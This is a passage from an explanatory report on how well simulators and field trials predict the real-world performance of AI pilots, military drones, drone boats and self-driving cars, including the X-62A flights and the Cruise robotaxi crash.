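Pope and colleagues also found that tiny numerical differences could change the outcome of a fight. When they ran the same agent on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real aircraft will differ from its simulated copy by far more than a millionth, so nobody should expect a simulator to predict how a particular dogfight will go. It might still predict the share of fights an agent wins, if the small differences help the agent about as often as they hurt it.

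### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. It skipped the drones because the Air Force had the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says skipping them saved a year or more. Safety pilots on board could take over from the software. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which tested its own agents on the aircraft, the X-62A's safety system also let teams change an agent and fly it again within hours.

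In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. More flights followed in April 2023. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the X-62A spent two weeks that September in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first and attacked only once the team had gained confidence in its safety.

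The agents had to behave differently in the live flights. Engineers first added limits to stop an agent from overloading the airframe, which the earlier simulations had lacked. The team also programmed in safety rules. According to a DARPA video described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. The two jets passed nose to nose, but *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force article, gives their closest distance as 2,000 feet, about 20 times that of Falco's closest passes.

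The flights met DARPA's stated aim of showing that learned software could fly a fighter aggressively within safety rules, but they couldn't show whether Falco's tactics would work in a real aircraft. Officials said the agents generally performed well but declined to say how often they had won.

### Conflicting accounts of the flights

Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said that when DARPA put its dogfighting software into a real aircraft, many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation were reasons for test pilots to "shut off the autonomy and kill the test right from the beginning" (quoted in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, April 2025).

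In DARPA's 2023 article, the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said there were no major issues in the December 2022 flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". This can fit Wallin's account. If a pilot ends a run because the aircraft is doing something odd, a programme manager may not call that a major issue, particularly if engineers can change the software and try again the same day.

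Kohler writes that test pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. That account covers only September 2023, after months of flights and software changes. If Wallin was describing the earlier flights, both accounts can be true.

Another statement by Hefron is harder to reconcile with Wallin's account. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, he says that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights leading up to the dogfights either. Hefron may have meant that no emergency forced them to intervene, and Wallin may have been counting runs that pilots chose to stop. But on a plain reading the two men disagree, and nobody has published flight logs that would settle it. Hefron ran the programme, so he knew what had happened and also had a reason to present it well. Wallin gave no dates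 or numbers, and he told the story at the launch of a report recommending that developers involve operators early, which the story supports.

Even if Wallin is right, the pilots' decisions don't show that the aircraft would have crashed or lost. He treats the problem as one of user acceptance. In its summary, his CNAS report *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that tactics learned in training may improve performance and still hinder adoption if developers neglect the concerns of testers and operators. A simulated dogfight has no safety pilot, so a tactic isn't recorded as a failure when it would alarm a pilot enough to stop it. More accurate physics wouldn't have changed that, but asking test pilots to watch the simulated fights might have.

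If Hefron is right that there were no takeovers, that is encouraging but limited evidence. The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. If these were independent trials of a single system, and none needed a takeover, the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate would be about 13% per flight. But pilots switched between several agents, and Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the same period, so each version had much less than 21 flights' worth of testing.

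### One policy in five aircraft

Because the military withheld so much information, outsiders can't tell which differences between simulation and flight mattered most. An experiment in *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) isolates one possible difference, though entirely within a simulator. BVR stands for "beyond visual range", meaning combat with missiles fired at aircraft too far away to see.

Sun and Tan divide the work of flying between two programs. A learned policy decides every 0.4 seconds how to change heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. A conventional controller then moves the control surfaces and throttle to carry out those commands. The same command needs different movements in different aircraft, so each type has its own controller settings.

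Researchers trained a policy only on the F-16. They then froze it and ran 960 one-on-one fights in each of five aircraft, against an opponent that followed fixed rules. They did this once with the right controller settings for each aircraft and once with the F-16 settings for all five.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with F-16 settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.81% | 53.13% |
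| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |

In the F-16, the settings are the same in both cases, and the small difference in results is well within chance. In the F-22, the policy went from winning four fights in five to winning none of 960. By the rule of three, its win rate there is below about 0.3%, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

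The policy was identical in both columns, so the controller settings must account for the change. The policy could still win in an F-22, but only if the aircraft carried out its decisions roughly as the F-16 had in training. Testing on the F-16 alone would not have revealed this. Training on several aircraft wasn't enough to fix the problem. Another policy, trained on all five types, won 77.08% of its fights in the F-22 with the right settings and 0.34% with the wrong ones.

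Moving from a simulated F-16 to a real one poses a milder version of the same problem, because a real jet won't respond exactly as its model does. But flying an F-22 with F-16 settings is a much bigger mismatch than engineers should normally face, so the fall to zero isn't an estimate of what happens in real flight. Part of the 80% score probably reflects the aircraft, because a simple rule-based pilot also did best in the F-22, winning 44% of its fights there compared with 32% in the F-16.

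Sun and Tan call these "legacy" results, meaning they come from an older experiment for which only the totals survive. Without records of the individual fights, nobody can check whether the F-22 lost control, ran into missiles or failed to get into a position to fire. The experiment also doesn't compare policies trained from different random seeds, though D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers with the same score on a familiar test can differ a great deal on an unfamiliar one. Sun and Tan therefore claim only that a policy can keep useful tactics across several simulated aircraft when each has a suitable controller. They don't claim that their training method is better than others, or that the simulator represents real combat.

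### Missile evasion in a real jet

More recent flights offer better evidence for simulators. In 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train AI agents to dodge missiles and then fly the agents in the X-62A. Aerospace America interviewed several people involved.

Lockheed's engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations and varied the conditions at random, a method known as domain randomisation. They expose the agent to many slightly different simulations, rather than trying to make one exactly right, in the hope that the real aircraft will fall within the range. This widens the range of conditions the simulator covers, but only for the properties that engineers think to vary.

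The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations, where students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents then flew the X-62A, over about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took back control once the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit by it, or exceeded a safety limit.

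Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly behaved as expected. One of the surprises came when an agent needed to turn left. Instead of banking left and pulling, as pilots usually do, it banked right and pushed, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The crew did not say whether the agent had also done this in the simulator, so it is unclear whether this counts as a failure of the simulator.

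All three participants Aerospace America interviewed thought the agents had managed the move from simulation to flight. The Aviationist quotes Lockheed's claim that more than 100 test points had shown "robust sim-to-real transfer". Lockheed has an interest in saying so, and neither article reports how often paired simulated and real runs agreed, which researchers have measured for self-driving cars. Still, several agents flew mostly as expected in a real jet, which would be hard to explain if the simulations had got its handling badly wrong.

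The staged approach also did things that flight testing alone could not. Lockheed says it trained the agents on billions of simulated missions, too many to fly in real aircraft. The simulations eliminated most of the weaker agents before anyone had to fly with them. Lockheed also used flight data to correct its simulator, so a few hours in the air could improve the next round of training.

Each stage tests only the parts that have become real by then.

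| Stage | Aircraft flown by the AI | Opponent or threat |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated | Simulated F-16, flown by another agent or a person |
| ACE, December 2022 | Real | Simulated aircraft |
| ACE, September 2023 | Real | Real F-16 with a human pilot |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Real | Simulated missile |

The Have Remy flights could reveal mistakes in how the simulator modelled the aircraft, but not in how it modelled the missile. If real missiles turn more tightly than the simulated ones, an agent could dodge every simulated missile in training and in the test flights, and still be hit in a war. The participants said the project was about whether the agents could move from the simulator to a real aircraft, not whether they escaped every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible.

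The flights also did not test whether the agents could manage without perfect information, because there was no real missile for a sensor to detect. The Aviationist reports that the X-62A is due to get a new radar, which should let testers check whether agents can recognise threats from sensor data.

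## Military drones and target recognition in field trials

The AI pilots of the X-62A have so far dodged only simulated missiles. Field trials expose equipment to real heat, dust and radio noise, and sometimes to soldiers assigned to defeat it. They involve less guesswork than simulators, but their results, like records of past wars, go out of date quickly.

Simulators and historical data can miss failures partly because of ordinary distribution shift. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes Army scouts who took small drones from the flat plains of Colorado to the Mojave Desert in California, where higher ridges cut their radio links. The scouts were drawing on lessons from Ukraine, but Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, pointed out that Ukrainian troops mostly hold fixed positions and don't have to carry their drones far. On their first day, the scouts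 exhausted themselves trying to haul 11 batteries up to an observation post, and they settled on two. A drone's record in Ukraine could therefore overstate how long a team on the move can keep it flying.

### When the enemy picks the conditions

An enemy who notices that jamming works will jam more, whereas a desert doesn't get hotter because a drone overheats. When an enemy adapts this way, the frequencies p(s) in the formula from the first section, F = Σ p(s) × f(s), depend on the failure rates f(s).

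| Condition | Share of test flights | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Dust | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Jamming | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.02 |

Testers would report that the drone fails on 2% of flights. If the enemy can jam half of all flights, the drone will fail on about 31%, even though its failure rate in each condition is the same as the testers measured. If engineers then cut the failure rate under jamming from 60% to 5%, and the enemy kept jamming half of all flights, the overall rate would drop to about 3%. But if the enemy switched to a decoy that fools the drone 40% of the time, and used it on half of all flights, the overall rate would be 21%.

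So no fixed set of probabilities describes the problem. An enemy who can freely choose the scenario can raise the failure rate to the largest f(s), however rare that scenario was in the tests. Real enemies have less freedom, because jammers cost money and give away their position, and an enemy has to discover a weakness before exploiting it, which is one reason armed forces keep test results secret. The frequencies recorded in an earlier war reflect what the enemy could do then and what worked against the equipment of the time.

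Testing for the worst case takes more trials than testing for the average. By the rule of three, 300 independent flights without a failure indicate that the average failure rate is below 1% for the mix of conditions tested. To show that the rate is below 1% in each of 20 conditions, testers need 300 flights without a failure in each, or 6,000 in all, and these still would not cover conditions the testers hadn't thought of.

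### A model that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, the program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Developers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it had rated its own accuracy at 90%.

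The sensor and the number of missiles changed in this test along with the viewing angle, although people often cite it as a case of a changed viewing angle alone. We can't tell from Simpson's remarks which change lowered the score, how many images the testers used, or whether the program mostly missed real missiles or reported missiles that weren't there. Those two errors would have very different consequences in a war. Simpson was describing a test, but Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions".

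The false confidence may be the more serious problem, as Simpson thought. Anyone who took the 90% at face value would expect 10 errors in 100 identifications but get about 75. Sending uncertain cases to a person won't catch mistakes the program makes with high confidence. Image classifiers commonly calculate confidence by comparing the scores of the possible answers. An image unlike anything in the training data can still give one answer a much higher score than the rest, so high confidence doesn't show that the image resembles the training data.

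Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when developers have too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Carmakers can photograph more pedestrians, but armed forces can't easily get more pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. They may have many overhead images and very few from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones, which again raises the question of whether the simulation is accurate.

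Testing the program on a second sensor was a form of external validation, and it exposed the weakness while the program was still experimental. Developers can list sensors and viewing angles in advance and test each one, but it is much harder to list the ways an enemy might hide or imitate a missile launcher.

The Army now trains its own target-recognition models on images from a range of environments so that they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. An operational unit has tried the technology, and a live flight test is planned at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. This should help with the problem Simpson described, but the training images can only include camouflage that somebody has already seen, and the Yuma test will take place in another desert.

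Every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. This limits the harm from such errors only if operators are able and willing to question what the software shows them, which many Patriot crews had learned not to do.

### Drone boats that stopped

The US Navy's 2025 trials of uncrewed boats had more mundane failures. In April, the Navy unit buying the boats announced a successful demonstration of software for controlling them and called it "a major step forward". Within months, Reuters reported two accidents. In one, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and rescuers got its captain out of the water. In the other, off California in July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its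 deck. The two drone boats that collided came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, but neither side said why, so the pause doesn't show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

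Another failure had occurred in May, The Wall Street Journal found. The Navy was launching about 30 boats that ran Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them in, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, which draws on the same reporting.

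These failures seem to have come from the connections between programs and between people and programs. None of the accounts describes a learned model misreading what it saw, and the failures did not require an enemy or unusual seas. Going idle may be a sensible response for a lone boat that has received a bad instruction, but it is a poor one in a crowded exercise, where another boat may run into it. Testing each boat alone would not have shown this. A simulation with many boats might have, if engineers had connected the real programs to it and deliberately sent them faulty messages.

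### Ten days in the Mojave

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. They fought a mock war against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the base. A British brigadier said that facing a trained opponent who was free to act was harder than a scripted simulation.

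News outlets abroad widely repeated The Wall Street Journal's unflattering account of the exercise. Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, opens by claiming that American AI systems had proved unable to fight. The details don't support that claim, because most of the failures involved heat, batteries and radio.

Temperatures reached about 43°C according to one general and 50.5°C according to a British newspaper. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, told DefenseScoop that it would overheat if he kept it in the air too long. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was changing the hardware, software and procedures. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) describes how some terminals for the Starlink satellite network also overheated and carried less data until soldiers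 cooled the antennas with wet T-shirts.

Batteries did badly in the heat as well. The operators of one drone had to wait for its battery to charge and then needed another ten minutes to launch it, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of that size in under a minute, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which also summarises the Journal's report. Other drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges. When the mock enemy jammed the video feed, soldiers found that flying the drone higher restored it. That worked for ten days in July, but a real enemy who noticed might find a way to jam the feed at greater heights.

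AI played a small part in the drone operators' work. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly home if they lost their link, and one software package let a single operator fly three at once. But soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves from the video and chose which to attack. None of those interviewed said their drones were connected to the Army's new command network, although Anduril said the Bolt-M was. According to Minval Politika's version of the Journal's report, the drones lacked full autonomy and AI did not help the operators, while Sky News Arabia's version was that soldiers didn't make full use of the autonomy and AI they had. Either way, the exercise provided little evidence about whether drone software can recognise targets in a desert.

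Hardware faults can also hide AI faults by ending flights before the software classifies a target. Suppose a team makes 100 flights, but overheating forces the drone to land early on 80 of them, so the software classifies targets on only 20. If it makes no mistakes on those 20, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on its error rate per flight, rather than the 3% it would give for 100 flights. Fixing the cooling could therefore expose errors, because the software would classify targets on many more flights.

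Soldiers also flew most drones much shorter distances than the makers advertise, partly because they shared the airspace with other aircraft and had only short time slots. These flights left the longer range untested, so they don't prove that the drones have poor range.

It was often hard to tell whether a drone was broken or had been mishandled. The division kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone, as they might in a war, which made the exercise more realistic but its failures harder to diagnose. One soldier reported a 30-second lag with Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone. The company called this "suspect" and said operators had received very little training. Hawley described the same difficulty when the Army tested new Patriot software with poorly trained crews. This time, Army evaluators compared soldiers' complaints with digital logs from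 the equipment, which should settle some of the disputes. However, they concentrated on the command network and had no results to share in August.

The Army used simulation alongside the live exercise. Borgeson (2026) explains in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that computer-generated units sent messages over the command network so that it carried as much traffic as it would in a bigger war. The officer in charge said his team was still working on ways to simulate weak and interrupted connections, and hoped to have a fuller model of effects such as jamming by the next experiment. The simulation could show whether the network would cope with a heavy load, but the Army needed the live exercise, on real desert and ridges, to find out which soldiers would lose their connection.

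The drones did have successes. A platoon leader who had lost most of his vehicles on the first day used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles without revealing his position. A Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it. Military officials also said that data-sharing tools had cut the time needed to plan missions and brief units by two-thirds.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The ideal comparison would be of the same drone under test jamming and under Russian jamming. The Pentagon came close to arranging one in June 2025, when its Defense Innovation Unit tested long-range attack drones against jamming on an Army range in Alaska. Two American and two Ukrainian companies had contracts, but *Jammed and confused* (Defense News, 2025) reports that only the American companies came, because the Ukrainian ones were flying their drones in the war.

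The remaining evidence is mostly complaints from users. Ukrainian soldiers told Reuters that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside. Their reports are good evidence of a problem in the field, but they don't show how misleading earlier tests were. That depends on how strong the jamming was in those tests and how the drone performed.

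### What the Pentagon asks of testers

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last rewritten in January 2023, requires such weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. It calls for realistic testing, and for more testing after a system is changed. Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

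The directive sets a goal but leaves others to work out how to meet it. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems gives more practical advice, and covers the data and the model as well as the finished weapon. In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force still lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and recommended putting a senior official in charge of that testing.

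In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the independent Pentagon office that had reported on Patriot's later tests, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors. He argued that much of its work duplicated what others did. The armed services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside those services now check whether the tests were hard enough.

### The case for failing early

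Hegseth has also told the Army to buy products that are ready now rather than wait for perfect ones. Supporters of this approach think failed trials are worth the money. Brigadier General Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense that the Army should see whether soldiers can work around the faults of commercial products before paying "quadruple the cost" for specially built equipment. Another official estimated that the new command equipment would cost at least 50% less than the old.

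Anduril makes a similar argument about its setbacks, which include two crashes of its Altius drone in Air Force tests in November 2025. A spokesperson told Reuters that test failures were a "natural – and intentional" part of development, and that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests. She said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results for those hours. Reuters could not establish how many test flights had failed, and without that number outsiders cannot judge whether the crashes were isolated.

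The argument is right about known faults, since the Bolt-M overheated in an exercise rather than a battle, and Anduril says it is working on the problem. It is a weaker reason to trust the repaired product, because a trial finds only the faults that its conditions provoke. Ten days in desert heat don't test how the drone handles ice on a rotor or a week of rain, and the T-shirt works only where soldiers have cold water to spare. Finding and fixing faults also can't show how many remain, as Butler and Finelli found with ordinary software.

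A better argument for speed is that no test range can reproduce everything a hostile army will try. The Ukrainian companies that missed the Alaska trial were learning about Russian jamming from the war itself, and some weaknesses will probably appear only in war. That is a reason to field drones early in small numbers, with a person deciding each strike and someone recording why each failure happened. It does much less to justify buying thousands before testers have spent time trying to make them fail.

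## Driving simulators and robotaxis

Self-driving car researchers have measured how often a simulated test and its real counterpart give the same result, which is missing from the accounts of military trials above. The researchers can copy a test track into a simulator, run a test there, and repeat it on the real track with a dummy in place of a pedestrian.

### A hesitant pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers drove around part of the site collecting hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans and photographs, and used these to build a simulated copy that included the bumps and cracks in the road.

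The researchers tested a single situation, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre of the car, so the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead had to be at least 40 centimetres from the bumper for the test to count as safe.

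The team simulated 1,294 combinations, and about 2% were unsafe. They picked seven to repeat on the track: two unsafe ones, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. They ran each several times, for 23 runs in total.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe in the real test, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe in the real test. The other three unsafe predictions were false alarms, and the other safe prediction was a case of false confidence. In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured centre to centre, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The car hit the dummy in one of the five runs that were unsafe both in simulation and in the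 real test.

Fremont and colleagues concluded that simulation is a good way to choose track tests, and their results support this. If they had picked combinations at random, around 98% would have been safe in simulation, and they might have spent the whole day on tests without seeing the car drive unsafely.

### How little 23 runs can show

The table is much weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted. One run out of 15 was unsafe, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for the rate of false confidence. The interval for the share of unsafe predictions that come true is 24% to 91%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 23 trials as independent when the team was repeating seven tests.

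A simulator with a low rate of false confidence can still miss many failures, because most simulated tests end in a pass. About 26 of the 1,294 tests were unsafe in simulation. If 62.5% of those would also be unsafe on the track, the simulator found about 16 real problems. If 1% of the roughly 1,268 passes would be unsafe on the track, the simulator missed about 13 more. At the observed rate of one in 15, it would have missed about 85.

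The figure of 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 "safe" runs, including the single case of false confidence, came from tests that the team had chosen for being close to failure. The other five runs were of comfortably safe tests and none went wrong, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 track runs without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 simulated passes is wrong. Eight people needed half a day to set up the experiment and another half a day to do about 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take 60 full days of driving, and they would cover only one kind of pedestrian at one junction.

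Some of the disagreement between the simulator and the track came from the track tests themselves. One test was unsafe in two of its four track runs. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across runs. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone pressed a button when a countdown ended.

To reduce this problem, Fremont and colleagues ran the simulator five times with the timings recorded in each of four track runs. The simulated runs were fairly similar to one another but differed from the real ones by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly account for a slight slope. They concluded that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests, but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

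The recordings also showed what had gone wrong inside Apollo. Before the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and trying to go first.

### A small car in four kinds of test

A later experiment did more to separate the possible causes of disagreement. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small indoor car in four ways. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, a real car drove around a room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. In the fourth, everything was real.

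The researchers tested two driving programs. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Program and course | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | All real |
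|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

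On the hard course, the same simulator gave false alarms for the camera program but missed real failures of the depth-sensor program. Engineers couldn't fix this by adding a safety margin, because a stricter simulator would catch more of the depth-sensor program's failures but also raise more false alarms for the camera program. How well a simulator predicts real failures depends on the system being tested as well as on the simulator.

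Under the same throttle commands, the simulated car also travelled about 30% farther than the real one. Using a real car removed nearly all of this error, but the camera program still failed all five runs on the hard course when its images were simulated. It passed all five when given real images with virtual objects added, so the simulated images probably caused the failures.

As a direct check on the depth-sensor program, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer had to rely on the sensor. The planner then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The real failures had come from errors in locating obstacles, and the simulated sensor had too little noise to produce those errors.

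The new room is a small example of a new situation, because the camera program had never trained there. The program failed every real run in it. The simulator reproduced the room's floor and lane markings, but the researchers think its unchanging visuals hid what was unfamiliar about the real room.

Mixed reality matched the real result in every row, but the samples are tiny and the car was more like a toy car than a robotaxi. The match of four failures in eight runs is partly luck, because even if the true failure rate were 50% in both settings, two sets of eight runs would have the same number of failures only about one time in five.

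### When more realism doesn't help

Few researchers have traced an error from the simulator through to the test result. In a 2026 survey of 235 studies of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four types: what the sensors detect, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one type, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Sensor data was the most common type, measured in 107 studies, while 34 studies measured safety outcomes.

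According to the survey, a flaw in the simulator may change the car's behaviour, which may turn a pass into a fail. Researchers need evidence for each step, which they can't get from comparing images alone. The survey could not establish how many of the 61 studies had provided such evidence.

A small flaw in a simulator can matter much more than a large one. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 30 miles an hour brakes and stops half a metre short of a pedestrian. If the real brakes respond a twentieth of a second later than the simulated ones, the real car travels another 67 centimetres before it starts to slow down, and hits the pedestrian. Correcting the colour of the sky in the same simulation might not change the result at all.

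Making a simulator more realistic can make its results worse. When two errors cancel out, as in the first section's example of scarce night driving and poor brakes, fixing only one makes the estimated overall failure rate less accurate.

Using several simulators doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. According to the survey, agreement between simulators doesn't show that a real car would behave the same way. The simulators may share the same error, just as, in Central Command's account, the two Patriot batteries both misidentified the F/A-18.

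The survey calls for more experiments that run the same software through matching simulated and physical tests and report results for all four combinations of pass and fail, with routine cases separated from borderline ones. Of the survey's 235 studies, 188 reported no public data, code or other test material, which makes it hard for others to compile these results from existing work.

### The Cruise collision

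Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in 2021. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at the junction of Fifth and Market Streets and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

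Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator, with a redacted copy of Exponent's as an appendix. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two reports into a single timeline.

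| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane | Predicted that she would cross the lane and kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | She was about to stop in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths on which she and the Nissan might collide, but did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her | Kept going at about 17.6 mph |
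| −2.0 | She had not yet separated from the Nissan | Lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Did not brake |
| −0.25 | She was almost at the bumper | Detected something in the way and sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph | Classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.83 | She was under the car, which had just stopped | Started to pull over |
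| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | Had detected wheel slip and slowed to a halt |

According to Exponent, the car would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. The software took about half a second longer to respond, and the car covered roughly 14 feet in that time.

After the impact, the software had to choose between stopping in place and moving out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent said led the car to move: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

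Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona who could look through a car's cameras. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, so nobody could have stopped it in time. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

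### What Cruise had tested

Nobody outside the company can say whether Cruise had ever simulated this kind of collision. Quinn Emanuel left the company's safety processes out of its review. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted.

According to Koopman, Cruise staff said after the crash that the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This suggests that they didn't think the car should be able to do this. But they were defending the car's performance at the time, so their comments don't show what engineers had tested beforehand.

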